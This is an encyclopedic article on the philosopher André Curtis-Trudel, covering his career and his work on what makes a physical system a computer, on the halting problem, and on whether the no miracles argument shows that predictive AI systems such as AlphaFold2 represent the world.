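# André Curtis-Trudel: philosopher of computation and of AI in science

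## Career from Calgary to Hong Kong and Cincinnati

André Curtis-Trudel is a philosopher of science and an assistant professor at the University of Cincinnati. Curtis-Trudel first wrote about what makes a physical thing a computer, and later about what scientists can learn from AI systems that predict well but whose inner workings are hard to follow. After the doctorate and before Cincinnati, Curtis-Trudel held a research post at Lingnan University in Hong Kong from 2022 to 2024. Papers written with colleagues from the Hong Kong years were still coming out in late 2025.

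### Degrees, and the first subject

Curtis-Trudel earned two bachelor's degrees from the University of Calgary in 2016, one in philosophy and one in computer science, according to the University of Cincinnati. A PhD in philosophy from Ohio State University followed in 2022. Ohio State's *Placement Record* gives the field as philosophy of science but doesn't list dissertation titles or supervisors. Curtis-Trudel's papers from those years give a fair idea of the dissertation's subject. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists three articles published by the end of 2022, and all three are about computation in physical systems.

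"Computation" has a mathematical sense and a physical one. In the mathematical sense, a machine that tracks whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s consists of two states, E and O, and a rule δ for moving between them. A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so δ(E, 1) = O, δ(O, 1) = E, and δ(s, 0) = s for either state s. This mathematical object has no weight and uses no electricity. Whether or not anybody ever builds one, a mathematician can prove things about it, for instance that if it starts in E, it ends in E after exactly those strings with an even number of 1s.

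Suppose a lamp has a push button that switches it on when it is off and off when it is on. Let f pair "off" with E, "on" with O, a press with 1, and a moment without a press with 0. The lamp follows the abstract rule if, whenever it is in physical state p and receives input i, its next state p′ satisfies f(p′) = δ(f(p), f(i)). It does, so the lamp arguably carries out the abstract computation. Philosophers call this relation *implementation*. *Physical computation* is computation by a concrete thing, such as a laptop or perhaps a brain, as opposed to computation as a mathematical object.

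Philosophers dispute whether a pairing like f is enough for implementation. The formula doesn't limit which physical states can be paired with which abstract ones, so even a rock might count as a computer. Curtis-Trudel's early papers are about what, if anything, must be added.

### The Lingnan project

In April 2022 Ohio State's philosophy department announced that Curtis-Trudel had accepted a three-year postdoc at Lingnan University (*Andre Curtis Trudel accepts a 3 year postdoc at Lingnan University*, 2022). Cincinnati lists the same period as a research assistant professorship. The two descriptions are compatible, because a notice Curtis-Trudel circulated for further posts on the same project offered suitably qualified postdocs that title (Curtis-Trudel, *3 Postdocs in Philosophy of Science, Lingnan University*, 2023). Curtis-Trudel left in 2024, before the three years were up.

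Darrell Rowbottom, a professor of philosophy at Lingnan, led the project, "Philosophy of Contemporary and Future Science". Lingnan University's *Philosophy of Contemporary and Future Science* lists its dates as 1 January 2022 to 30 June 2027. Hong Kong's Research Grants Council funded it with HK$7,798,380, about one million US dollars, through a Senior Research Fellowship. This was the council's first such fellowship for work in philosophy, according to *$1 Million Grant for Work on Philosophy of Contemporary and Future Science* (2021), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

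Rowbottom started from the observation that scientists now run simulations, search enormous databases for patterns, and give AI some tasks that humans cannot do. The announcement at Daily Nous listed several questions that follow from this. How far can an experiment on a computer substitute for one in the laboratory or the field? How can scientists from different areas settle disagreements about what counts as a good method? What are the advantages and disadvantages of giving AI particular jobs within science? Philosophers and scientists planned to work on these questions together, and the grant paid for postdocs and a PhD scholarship, each with placements among scientists in Hong Kong and the UK.

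The postdocs did a good deal of their writing with other people. The 2023 notice that Curtis-Trudel sent out lists joint research (including with scientists), co-authored papers, grant proposals, workshops and reading groups, along with one or two courses a year. Those terms are for later recruits, but Curtis-Trudel's own were probably much the same. According to the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre, a Lingnan body that works closely with the project, the core team was Rowbottom, Curtis-Trudel and William Peden. The centre lists them under the dates 2022–2027, which are the dates of the project, not of Curtis-Trudel's appointment. The project also had eleven outside collaborators, including the philosophers Alexander Bird, Florian Boge and Sabina Leonelli and the physicist Tjonnie Li of the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

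Peden and Li have both been co-authors of Curtis-Trudel's. A conference programme from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS 2022) lists Peden as chair of a symposium on machine learning in science. Curtis-Trudel, Li, Peden and Rowbottom contributed a talk on machine learning and "noise-dominated measurement", which is roughly the extraction of a faint signal from data that are mostly noise. Li was also the third author, with Curtis-Trudel and Rowbottom, of a paper on gravitational-wave astronomy that Lingnan University dates to December 2025, more than a year after Curtis-Trudel's Hong Kong post ended.

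### Rowbottom and the realism debate

Rowbottom brought a long-running interest in the debate over scientific realism to the project, and it shaped the joint papers. *Scientific realism* is the view that successful theories are probably at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can observe, such as the electrons physicists use to explain many observations. Anti-realists deny that a theory's success supports so much. Many of them rely on a theory's predictions, and use the word "electron" in making them, without believing what the theory says about the unobservable world.

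An old case shows why the dispute has lasted. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel put forward a wave theory of light. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, and took this as a refutation. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. For a realist this is the sort of success that would be a miracle if the theory had nothing right about light, and philosophers accordingly call the general form of the reasoning the *no miracles argument*. But physicists of the time went on to understand Fresnel's waves as vibrations in an ether, a medium filling all of space, and their successors gave the ether up. An anti-realist can therefore point to the same episode as one where a striking prediction came along with a false picture of what the world contains. (The usual realist reply is that the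 equations survived, and that they were what earned the success.)

Rowbottom takes the anti-realist side. Lingnan University lists a 2019 book by Rowbottom, *The Instrument of Science: Scientific Anti-Realism Revitalised*. Rowbottom's earlier work on *unconceived alternatives* had won a research prize from mainland China's Ministry of Education, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University Philosophy professor clinches prestigious research award*. Unconceived alternatives are serious rivals to accepted theories that no scientist has yet thought of. If such rivals probably exist, beating all known competitors is weaker evidence for a theory than it looks. Rowbottom extended this worry from theories to observations, methods, instruments, experiments and more.

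In one of their joint papers, Curtis-Trudel, Peden and Rowbottom apply the no miracles argument to AI systems.

### The turn to AI

Curtis-Trudel's subject changed from computation to AI around the end of 2022. Every article that PhilPeople lists for Curtis-Trudel up to 2022 is about computation. On 16 December 2022, Rowbottom, Curtis-Trudel and Peden gave a talk titled "Evidence, Computation, and AI", and a paper with nearly the same title came out in 2023. The paper is about whether scientific evidence can go beyond anything a scientist has had in mind or ever could have. More papers on AI followed in 2024 and 2026.

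Curtis-Trudel continued to work on computation after taking up AI in science. "Computation in Context", a paper on implementation, appeared in 2025, though journals are slow enough that the date is weak evidence of when the work was done. At Lingnan University, Curtis-Trudel professed interests in the philosophy of science, cognitive science and mathematics, and especially in questions about knowledge that arise from scientists' use of AI "and other computational techniques". The later Cincinnati profile lists two current projects, one on the nature of computational explanation and one on AI in science. Curtis-Trudel does not give a reason anywhere for taking up the newer subject, but the Lingnan post was on a project with AI among its stated topics, and a computer science degree and years of work on what computers are made Curtis-Trudel an obvious choice for it.

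The case study in the 2023 paper was AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. AlphaFold2 is a neural network, and the philosophical trouble with such networks starts with how engineers make them. A network consists of layers of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the answer on. At first the weights are more or less random, and so is the output. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After many repetitions on a large set of examples, the millions of weights (many billions in the largest systems) together give good answers.

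Nobody chose any of those numbers, and none is labelled. An engineer can print out every weight and check every multiplication and still have no idea what feature of proteins a given unit responds to, if any. Philosophers use *opacity* to mean that people cannot readily follow the workings the system has learned. Publishing the weights does not remove this opacity, because it has nothing to do with secrecy.

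Long programs that people write by hand can also be hard to follow. The philosopher Michael Stuart, in *Artificial Intelligence + Computation*, summarises a 2019 study with Nancy Nersessian of a systems biology laboratory, where modellers lacked easy access to their own models because of length, formal complexity and quirks in the code. But somebody wrote each line of that code for a reason, which a patient reader can often recover, whereas nobody wrote the rule that a trained network follows. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, draws a related contrast for scientific instruments. Traditional instruments convert a reading into the quantity of interest using a fixed function with a physical motivation (a thermometer works because mercury expands with heat), whereas newer methods learn the conversion from data.

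Opacity is easily confused with a second complaint, that AI gives answers without understanding. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* lists AlphaFold among the "black-box" applications because its impressive results did little to explain the mechanisms by which proteins fold. It also raises the concern that funders who think the folding problem is solved may cut back on basic research into molecular dynamics. This complaint is about what biologists know about proteins, whereas opacity is about what anyone knows about the network. The two problems often occur together, but a researcher might work out in detail how AlphaFold2 gets its answers and find that its method has little to do with how a protein folds in a cell.

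Opacity also makes the realism debate awkward to apply to AI. Fresnel's theory contains statements about light, and one can ask whether they are true. A trained network has only weights, with no statements about proteins to assess. Anyone who argues from AlphaFold2's success that it has got something right about the world must first explain what inside it could be right or wrong.

### The edited volume

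Curtis-Trudel, Rowbottom and David Barack are the editors of *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Science: Methodological and Epistemological Studies*, which is under contract with Routledge. Contributors still list it as forthcoming. Stuart describes a chapter based on qualitative research among space scientists, who cared mainly about whether AI could help them solve particular problems and, more generally, extend what they are able to do. The chapter uses this finding to develop an account of one kind of scientific progress as the improvement of scientific abilities.

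Another chapter, "AI empiricism: the only game in town?", argues against the dominance of empiricism in machine learning research. Empiricism here means the idea that a system should get its abilities mostly by general-purpose learning from data, with little built-in structure. The chapter grants that engineers normally build deep networks this way and that the results have been a resounding success.

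### The Catastrophic Risk Centre, and Cincinnati

From 2023 to 2024 Curtis-Trudel was also a fellow of the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre. The fellowship is poor evidence of any views about the dangers of AI, because the centre and Rowbottom's project were both based in Lingnan's philosophy department, and others there also combined an academic post with a fellowship of the centre. Yee (2024), for instance, reports becoming a research assistant professor and a research fellow of the centre in the same month. Neither of Curtis-Trudel's university profiles mentions AI risk, safety or governance, and no paper on the PhilPeople list is about any of them. This record doesn't show whether Curtis-Trudel is worried about advanced AI or thinks the worry is overblown.

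The University of Cincinnati now lists Curtis-Trudel as an assistant professor of philosophy, and Ohio State describes the position as tenure-track. Curtis-Trudel also edits the "Artificial Intelligence in Science" category on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing. The most recent work goes somewhat beyond the Lingnan themes. It includes a 2026 piece in *Nature Astronomy* on what understanding means when astronomers rely on AI, and a forthcoming paper on whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have beliefs.

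## When a physical system counts as a computer

On the *simple mapping account*, a physical system needs only a pairing like the one for the push-button lamp to implement a computation. This is a problem for the account because nearly everything has such a pairing.

A rock's molecules never stop moving, so over five seconds the rock passes through five different detailed states, r1 to r5. If we pair r1, r3 and r5 with a state A, and r2 and r4 with a state B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABA, just as a machine that alternates between two states would. If we instead pair r1 and r4 with A, r2 and r5 with B, and r3 with C, the rock goes through the three-state sequence ABCAB over the same five seconds. Hilary Putnam argued along these lines in the late 1980s, and John Searle made a similar point in 1992. The conclusion is *unlimited pancomputationalism*, the claim that every physical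 system implements every computational model at once.

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, gives the argument in a general form. Let M be any computational model with a transition rule T_M, and sort the rock's detailed states into exactly as many types as M has states. Let f pair the types with M's states one to one. Now define a physical transition rule T_P by stipulating that T_P(s₁) = s₂ exactly when T_M(f(s₁)) = f(s₂). The rock's states, taken with T_P, have the same structure as M, and the only fact about the rock in the argument is how many states it has. (Strictly, this yields a relation of the right shape among the rock's states, not a guarantee that the rock moves along it. Putnam's trick of grouping the states after the fact closes that gap for a single run.)

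If this is right, it threatens computational explanations. Suppose a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n items. We might explain this by saying that it uses selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item. Mergesort, which sorts each half of the list and then combines them, would take time proportional only to n log n. But if the laptop implements both methods, and the rock does too, saying that the laptop uses selection sort doesn't explain why it takes n² time. We also couldn't predict the route of a robot that implements every route-finding method at once, because any route it takes will fit one of them.

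Most philosophers respond by restricting which pairings count. One restriction requires the pairing to hold for what the system would have done with other inputs. The lamp meets this requirement, since it would have stayed off if nobody had pressed the button, whereas Putnam's pairing covers only what happened during the five seconds. Others require the system to have the right causal structure, or states that represent something, or parts whose function is to compute. Curtis-Trudel counts seven such families of restriction and finds that none is clearly the best.

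### One circuit, two gates

A milder problem remains even for systems that everyone agrees are computers. For example, a circuit might have two inputs and one output, and give 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts.

| Inputs | Output | Reading 5 V as 1 | Reading 5 V as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
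| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is the table for OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The wiring and what the circuit would do with other inputs are the same in both cases, so the usual restrictions don't determine which function it computes. Both assignments have been used in practice, with some early electronic computers using the reverse one. According to Bowker (2022), in *Introducing new work on indeterminacy and underdetermination*, the earliest known description of the ambiguity comes from an engineer, Ralph Slutz, in the 1950s.

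### Two accounts of computation

In *Why do we need a theory of implementation?*, Curtis-Trudel (2020) argues that a single account of computation, covering both mathematical objects and physical things with no special relation between them, will not work. Philosophers had mostly kept two accounts already but had offered little argument for doing so. The paper came out in a journal in 2022, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* now cites it for its conclusion.

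A single definition of computing would be hard to find, because it would have to cover both mathematical machines and physical ones. A mathematical Turing machine is a set of states and a table of transitions. It takes no time to run, and nothing causes its next state. If having that structure is enough for computing, a rock computes as much as a laptop does. If computing also requires causes and time, the mathematical machine doesn't compute, and it becomes odd to call the theorems about it a theory of computation. Keeping two separate accounts avoids the dilemma, but philosophers then have to explain how the two are related, and Curtis-Trudel thinks they have not yet done so.

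### Resembling a blueprint

Curtis-Trudel's first proposal was *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020), published in a journal in 2021. The usual restrictions work from the bottom up, by limiting which physical states can enter the pairing. Curtis-Trudel works from the top down, by changing what those states are paired with. On this view, a physical system computes to the extent that it resembles a *computational architecture*, a sort of blueprint for a computing device.

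The model is Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Turing's machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that scans one square at a time, writes or erases a symbol, and moves one square left or right. These are causal and spatial features, and Turing chose them by thinking about how a human clerk works through a calculation. Blueprints for modern chips are far more specific and even include how the processor overlaps successive instructions. A rock has no head or tape, so it isn't a Turing machine, no matter how anyone pairs its states with the machine's states.

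Resemblance comes in degrees. Choose a set F of relevant features. Let F_C be those that the architecture C specifies and F_P those that the physical system P has. Then

Res(F, C, P) = |F_C ∩ F_P| − |F_C − F_P| − |F_P − F_C|

or, in words, the number of shared features, minus those that P lacks, minus those that P has and C doesn't call for. If a blueprint calls for four features and a device has three of them plus one extra, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, against a maximum of 4. Implementation needs a "sufficiently high" score, which Curtis-Trudel admits is a placeholder.

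The view has the advantage of explaining why physical computing should involve causes at all. Someone who starts from pure mathematics and then adds a causal requirement seems to be adding it just to avoid counting rocks as computers. This view doesn't need to add the requirement, because it treats the architecture as causal from the beginning.

The score depends heavily on the choice of F, though. Any laptop has many features that no blueprint includes, such as its weight and the stickers on its lid, and each would lower the score if F included it. Curtis-Trudel concedes in a note that the answer to the triviality worry depends partly on which features are in question.

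A more serious objection is that very different materials can apparently perform the same computation. An AND gate can be made from transistors or, in Ned Block's example, from mice, string and cheese, and no single blueprint covers both. Curtis-Trudel replies by dividing features into physical, syntactic (the patterns among states) and semantic (what the states represent), and weighting each class. If physical and semantic features get zero weight, the two gates resemble each other in pattern. But the account relied on physical features to exclude the rock. The reply therefore works only if pattern resemblance is used to compare systems that already count as computers on other grounds. In that case, the mouse gate needs its own blueprint before it can be compared with other systems.

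The view doesn't help much with the AND/OR circuit either. A blueprint can specify that 5 volts stands for 1, which distinguishes an AND architecture from an OR architecture with the same wiring. But that leaves open what makes 5 volts stand for 1 in this particular circuit.

### Labelling schemes

In "The Determinacy of Computation" (2022), Curtis-Trudel argues that nothing about the circuit alone determines whether it computes AND or OR. A system has a definite computational identity only relative to a *labelling scheme*, an idea from Jack Copeland. A scheme first groups detailed physical states into types ("within a small margin of 5 volts") and then assigns each type a mathematical value. Under a given scheme, the circuit computes either AND or OR, but not both. An engineer who explains how an adding circuit works by pointing to its AND gates has already fixed a scheme, so the indeterminacy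 doesn't undermine the explanation. Bowker finds it satisfying that this answer turns a puzzle about the nature of computation into a question about scientific explanation, where there are always many true descriptions to choose from.

Bowker reports that Nir Fresco, Copeland and Marty Wolf set a stricter requirement, that anyone who explains a cognitive system by saying it computes a particular function must show that it computes that function determinately, if necessary by looking at the larger system around it. This is reasonable for a brain, where no engineer set the convention. But looking at more circuitry won't settle which function is computed, because swapping the labels on every wire at once turns each AND into an OR and each OR into an AND, and the description of the whole stays as consistent as before. Only something outside the labels, such as an animal's behaviour, could favour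 one reading.

In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel extends the same answer from a circuit with two readings to the larger problem of unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system performs every computation. The paper doesn't deny this view, but compares computation to counting. Gottlob Frege observed in 1884 that a pile of playing cards has no number in its own right, since it is both fifty-two cards and one pack. It is also a hundred and four half-cards, and with enough ingenuity one could find a concept that gives the pile almost any number. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the question "How many cards?" settles which concept to use, and the other counts answer different questions.

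Implementation is therefore a three-way relation, in which P implements M relative to a labelling scheme L. The rock still implements everything, but relative to a different scheme each time. Computational explanation survives because people often have good reasons for using one scheme. Chip designers build circuits to settle into one of two voltage ranges, so a scheme that groups states by those ranges is hardly arbitrary. Neuroscientists have a harder job because finding the right scheme is part of their research, but the scheme has to fit both what is known about the tissue and the behaviour they want to explain. Relative to a scheme based on neurons and firing rates, a healthy visual system may compute depth where an injured one doesn't, and a rock computes nothing because it has no firing rates.

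The drawback is that there is no longer a single list of the things that compute. If the best scheme for laptops doesn't apply to brains, then brains don't compute relative to that scheme. Curtis-Trudel accepts this, and also that scientists with different schemes may sometimes talk past each other.

Curtis-Trudel addressed a shorter statement of the argument, *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, to Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, whose book *The Physical Signature of Computation* defends a general test for whether a physical system computes. Their reply is the best objection to the view. They point out that a count of half-cards objectively measures the pile relative to one way of dividing it up, but say the pancomputationalist's labels "capture nothing about the physical structure and dynamics of a system". They also ask which scientific context benefits from leaving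 aside the question of what it takes to compute.

The rock example supports them. Curtis-Trudel suggests that the labelling lets one predict that the rock will be in A after it has been in B. But whoever drew up the labelling had to know the rock's sequence of physical states beforehand, so the prediction adds nothing to what they knew. Curtis-Trudel can agree that such a scheme is useless, and does say that some schemes are preferable because they predict well in new situations. But that standard isn't specific to one context, and it looks much like the start of a general test. The remaining dispute is largely over whether to call the rock's computation unreal or merely pointless. Curtis-Trudel gives a modest reason for calling it pointless: "it lets us avoid questions better left unasked".

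Mistakes are another difficulty. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo says that one aim of a theory of computation is to distinguish correct computing from *miscomputation*. Suppose a transistor in the AND gate burns out and the output stays at 0 volts. Relative to the usual scheme, the circuit now perfectly implements the function that always gives 0. We can call this a fault only by appealing to what the designer wanted. A brain has no designer, so the standard would have to come from something else, perhaps biological function.

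### Whether the positions fit together

The 2025 paper applies the 2022 paper's answer to a harder case. The claim that physical computation needs its own account is compatible with both papers, but the earlier resemblance view is not. On the resemblance view, a rock does not implement a Turing machine, whereas on the later view it does, relative to some contrived scheme, and this is harmless. The later view also brings back the mapping account that the resemblance view was meant to replace. *Computation in Context* cites the 2022 paper on determinacy but not the one on resemblance, which suggests that Curtis-Trudel moved on from the resemblance view.

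The resemblance view can be partly saved by treating resemblance as a guide to choosing a labelling scheme rather than as the definition of computing. An engineer can learn from a chip's blueprint which voltages matter and what they stand for, so the blueprint is a good source of labelling schemes.

### Why no laptop solves the halting problem

In 2023 Curtis-Trudel turned to computational explanations, particularly *limitative explanations*, which explain why computation cannot solve a problem. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

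Turing showed that no program does this for every case. In modern dress, the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program p and input x, and always correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build a program D. Given a program p, D asks H what p does when its input is p's own text. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
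3. Run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have answered "halts", so D loops. If D loops, H must have answered "runs forever", so D halts.
4. Either way there is a contradiction, so H doesn't exist.

Curtis-Trudel (2023) describes one practical consequence of this result in *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science*. No compiler, a program that translates other programs, can always produce the shortest possible equivalent of the program it is given. The shortest program that never halts is a one-line loop, so such a compiler would have to recognise every program that never halts, which no compiler can do.

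Many philosophers treat computational explanation as causal. On a mechanistic version, one explains what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and their organisation. On an interventionist version, one shows how the result would change if something else were changed. "Limitative Computational Explanations" (2023) argues that neither version fits, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. The proof that a laptop cannot solve the problem mentions no part of any laptop, and a full description of the chip would add nothing to it. There is also no component to adjust, since the proof still applies if the program is rewritten. Even under different laws of force, the laptop would be unable to solve the problem. Curtis-Trudel compares the bridges of Königsberg, whose layout made it impossible to cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk.

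Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the causal view in a precise form. Let L be a physical system or neural network, H a computation (not the program in the proof), and i an intervention on L, such as holding one unit at a fixed value. A map ω translates the intervention into a change to the computation, and a map τ translates the resulting states. L implements H when

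τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention in a chosen set. Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the computation. This suits the question of why a network gave one answer and not another. The halting theorem answers a different sort of question, about what no program could do.

An interventionist can reply that changing the programming language would make a difference. If programmers used a language with no unbounded loops, every program would halt and the checker would be trivial to write. But this change works by altering which programs the problem covers, and the reason it makes a difference is still mathematical. The case for non-causal explanation therefore seems to hold, though that depends on how broadly one understands "intervention".

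The harder objection is that the theorem may not apply to laptops, because it concerns machines with unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory has finitely many configurations, so it must eventually halt or repeat one, and if it repeats one it will loop forever. Its halting problem is therefore solvable in principle, though not in practice, since eight gigabytes of memory allow a number of configurations about twenty billion digits long. Curtis-Trudel replies that finite memory is an accident of the world we live in, and that adding more leaves the machine's basic operations unchanged. This seems right. A finite laptop can't add numbers of every length either. With unlimited memory, it could add them all but still couldn't solve the halting problem, and the theorem explains that difference.

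A laptop is closer to a *register machine*, which does arithmetic on numbered memory locations, than to a Turing machine, with its tape and head. But each kind of machine can simulate the other, so if a register machine could solve the halting problem, a Turing machine could too. No Turing machine can, so no register machine can either, and neither can a physical system that implements one.

### Explaining without a definition of computing

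Andrew Richmond questions whether understanding computational explanations of the brain requires an account of implementation. Philosophers have assumed that such explanations simply claim that the brain computes, and so that they must first work out what computing is. In "How computation explains" (2025; abstract on PhilPeople), Richmond argues that they can instead describe the concepts and formal tools that these explanations bring to the study of the brain. If so, neuroscientists can learn a great deal from computational models while the dispute about rocks remains unresolved.

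Curtis-Trudel partly agrees with Richmond, and cites Richmond's paper as a promising step towards the closer study of scientific practice that labelling schemes call for. They disagree about whether explanation still depends on implementation. Richmond's argument is about the brain, and it is persuasive where a model is useful because it helps researchers organise data and think of experiments. It is less persuasive for the halting problem, because a theorem about Turing machines explains something about a laptop only if the laptop is suitably related to a Turing machine. An account of that relation is a theory of implementation, even if a thin one.

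In a 2023 review of Primiero's *On the Foundations of Computing*, listed on PhilPeople, Curtis-Trudel finds the book's account of physical computation obscure at crucial points and not wholly satisfactory on miscomputation. At the end, Curtis-Trudel tentatively suggests that the engineering side of computing doesn't need a theory of physical computation. Someone building an AND gate needs voltage thresholds, failure rates and a convention for which voltage represents 1, and can get all of these without a theory of which physical systems compute.

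## Whether AI's predictive success shows that it represents the world

*Evidence, computation and AI* (2023), the first of Curtis-Trudel's joint papers on AI, is about whether an AI's output can be evidence before anyone reads it. AlphaFold2, for example, can predict a protein's shape and save the result to a file that nobody opens. If evidence has to be something a scientist knows or believes, that file isn't evidence. The paper uses confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports hypotheses, to consider the alternative view that it could be. Rowbottom, Curtis-Trudel and Peden almost certainly wrote the paper, because its abstract matches that of their 2022 talk nearly word for word and other philosophers cite it as the work of Rowbottom and colleagues.

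In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?* (2024), Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel ask whether AlphaFold2's predictive success is a reason to think that it accurately represents proteins. Khosrowi and Finn cite the paper in *Can generative AI produce novel evidence* and take up a related question, pointing out that calling an AI output "evidence" rather than "a hypothesis" changes how researchers should treat it. A biologist who regards a predicted structure as a hypothesis will want to test it, while one who regards it as evidence may use it to test something else, relying on AlphaFold2 to get proteins right.

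### Why the success of one theory proves little

Applied to a single theory, with T for "the theory is approximately true" and S for "the theory predicts successfully", the no miracles argument runs:

- P(S | T) is high.
- P(S | not T) is low.
- Therefore P(T | S) is high.

This argument is invalid because its premises leave out P(T), the probability that the theory was approximately true before anyone looked at its success. Ignoring this probability is the *base rate fallacy*. Suppose that approximately true theories succeed with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1, but that only one theory in a hundred is approximately true. Out of 1,000 theories, 9 of the 10 approximately true ones succeed, and so do 99 of the other 990. A successful theory therefore has only about an 8% chance (9 in 108) of being approximately true. A realist could assume a higher starting probability, but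 the anti-realist denies that assumption.

The 2024 paper gets round this with a version from Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, which brings in how often theories in a whole domain succeed. Scientists can at least gather evidence about that. Overall success is a mixture of the successes of true and false theories:

P(S) = P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × (1 − P(T))

Rearranging gives the missing number:

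P(T) = (P(S) − P(S | not T)) / (P(S | T) − P(S | not T))

In the paper's example, the two likelihoods are again 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.3 of theories succeed, so P(T) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 are approximately true. Of those, 225 succeed, as do 75 of the other 750. A successful theory is therefore approximately true with probability 225/300 = 0.75, even though most theories fail.

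Only the first row below comes from the paper. The others are further calculations with the same formula, keeping P(S | T) at 0.9.

| Theories that succeed | P(S \| not T) | P(T) before success | P(T) after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The third row shows how much depends on the success rate. The last row is more of a problem for realists. An anti-realist who points to Fresnel's ether will say that false theories succeed fairly often, and raising the rate at which they succeed from 0.1 to 0.25 is enough to defeat the argument. Counting successes doesn't help, since one would need to know which of the successful theories were false. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel claim only that if the argument is sound, a matching argument about AI is sound too.

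### Carrying the argument over to AI

The AI version replaces theories with predictive AI systems used in science, and approximate truth with accurate representation. A system is likely to predict well if it accurately represents its target, and unlikely to otherwise. So, given how often such systems succeed, a successful one probably represents its target accurately.

One obstacle is that a trained network contains no sentences, and so apparently nothing that could be true. The authors answer that truth is a special case of faithful representation. A map can correctly show that the Nile is 4,100 miles long, even though it isn't a sentence. Accuracy also comes in degrees, as approximate truth does. Many philosophers of science think of theories as collections of models, so they too have to talk about accuracy rather than strict truth.

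It is harder to say what makes an internal state of a network a *representation*, meaning that it is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Ronald Giere held that scientific representation needs an agent's intentions. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so somebody has to choose which resemblances matter. Resemblance also runs both ways, so it can't explain why a portrait represents its sitter but not the reverse. The authors reply that aboutness would solve both problems and doesn't require an agent. On the leading naturalistic theories of mental content, a brain state can be about something because of what causes it, how its structure matches the thing, or what function it has. Nobody intends the states of their visual cortex to stand for edges. If brains represent in this way, networks could too.

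That shows only that AlphaFold2 *could* contain representations. To show that it does, the authors say its interactions with its environment would be mysterious without them. This is no-miracles reasoning again, so it gives someone who doubts such reasoning no independent reason to accept that AlphaFold2 contains representations.

There is also no obvious theory inside a network, but the authors argue that successful predictions never come from a theory alone. Their example is the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet must be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He needed Newton's law of gravitation, an idealised model of planets as points, mathematical approximations, and the assumption that the new planet's orbit was about twice the size of Uranus's. That assumption came from the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern that fits some planets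 but is far from true in general. The authors conclude that everything used to make a prediction, taken together, has to be accurate on the whole. In a network this might include counterparts of laws, models and starting conditions.

This seems right about Neptune. But if a successful prediction can rely on something as wrong as the Titius–Bode law, we can learn little about any one component from its success. When a network is opaque, scientists would most like to know about its components.

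### AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 became well known through CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition in which systems predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up (a carbon atom is roughly 1.5 ångströms across). The 2024 paper sets out to explain this success.

In the system's first stage, a component called the Evoformer compares a protein's sequence of amino acids, its building blocks, with the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, which tend to fold in similar ways. It produces two tables of numbers, one with information about the sequence and its relatives, and the other about the likely relative positions of pairs of amino acids. The second stage turns these tables into a three-dimensional structure and improves it over several rounds. Engineers call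 the tables the "single representation" and the "pair representation", but these names don't establish that the tables represent the protein in the philosophical sense.

The authors support the claim that inaccurate systems rarely succeed by asking us to imagine that AlphaFold2 systematically misrepresented proteins, perhaps by breaking geometrical rules. One such rule is that the distance between two atoms can't be greater than the length of a detour through a third. A system that broke such rules would probably predict badly. But a sceptic may think that AlphaFold2 doesn't represent proteins at all, rather than that it misrepresents them, and the example doesn't show how well a system of that kind would predict.

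A more familiar objection is that training explains the success, because engineers adjusted the network until it gave good answers. The authors reply with a comparison from Jarrett Leplin. The rules of Wimbledon explain why the finalists are great players, because weak players are eliminated earlier, but they don't explain what makes these particular players great. Similarly, training explains how DeepMind got a good network but not what makes the network good. If AlphaFold2 had appeared fully formed on DeepMind's servers, it would predict just as well. I find nothing wrong with this reply, though a different worry about selection remains.

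Research groups discard networks that don't work and publish the ones that do, so the success rate is higher among known systems than among all trained systems. As the table shows, an inflated rate makes the conclusion look much more probable than it is.

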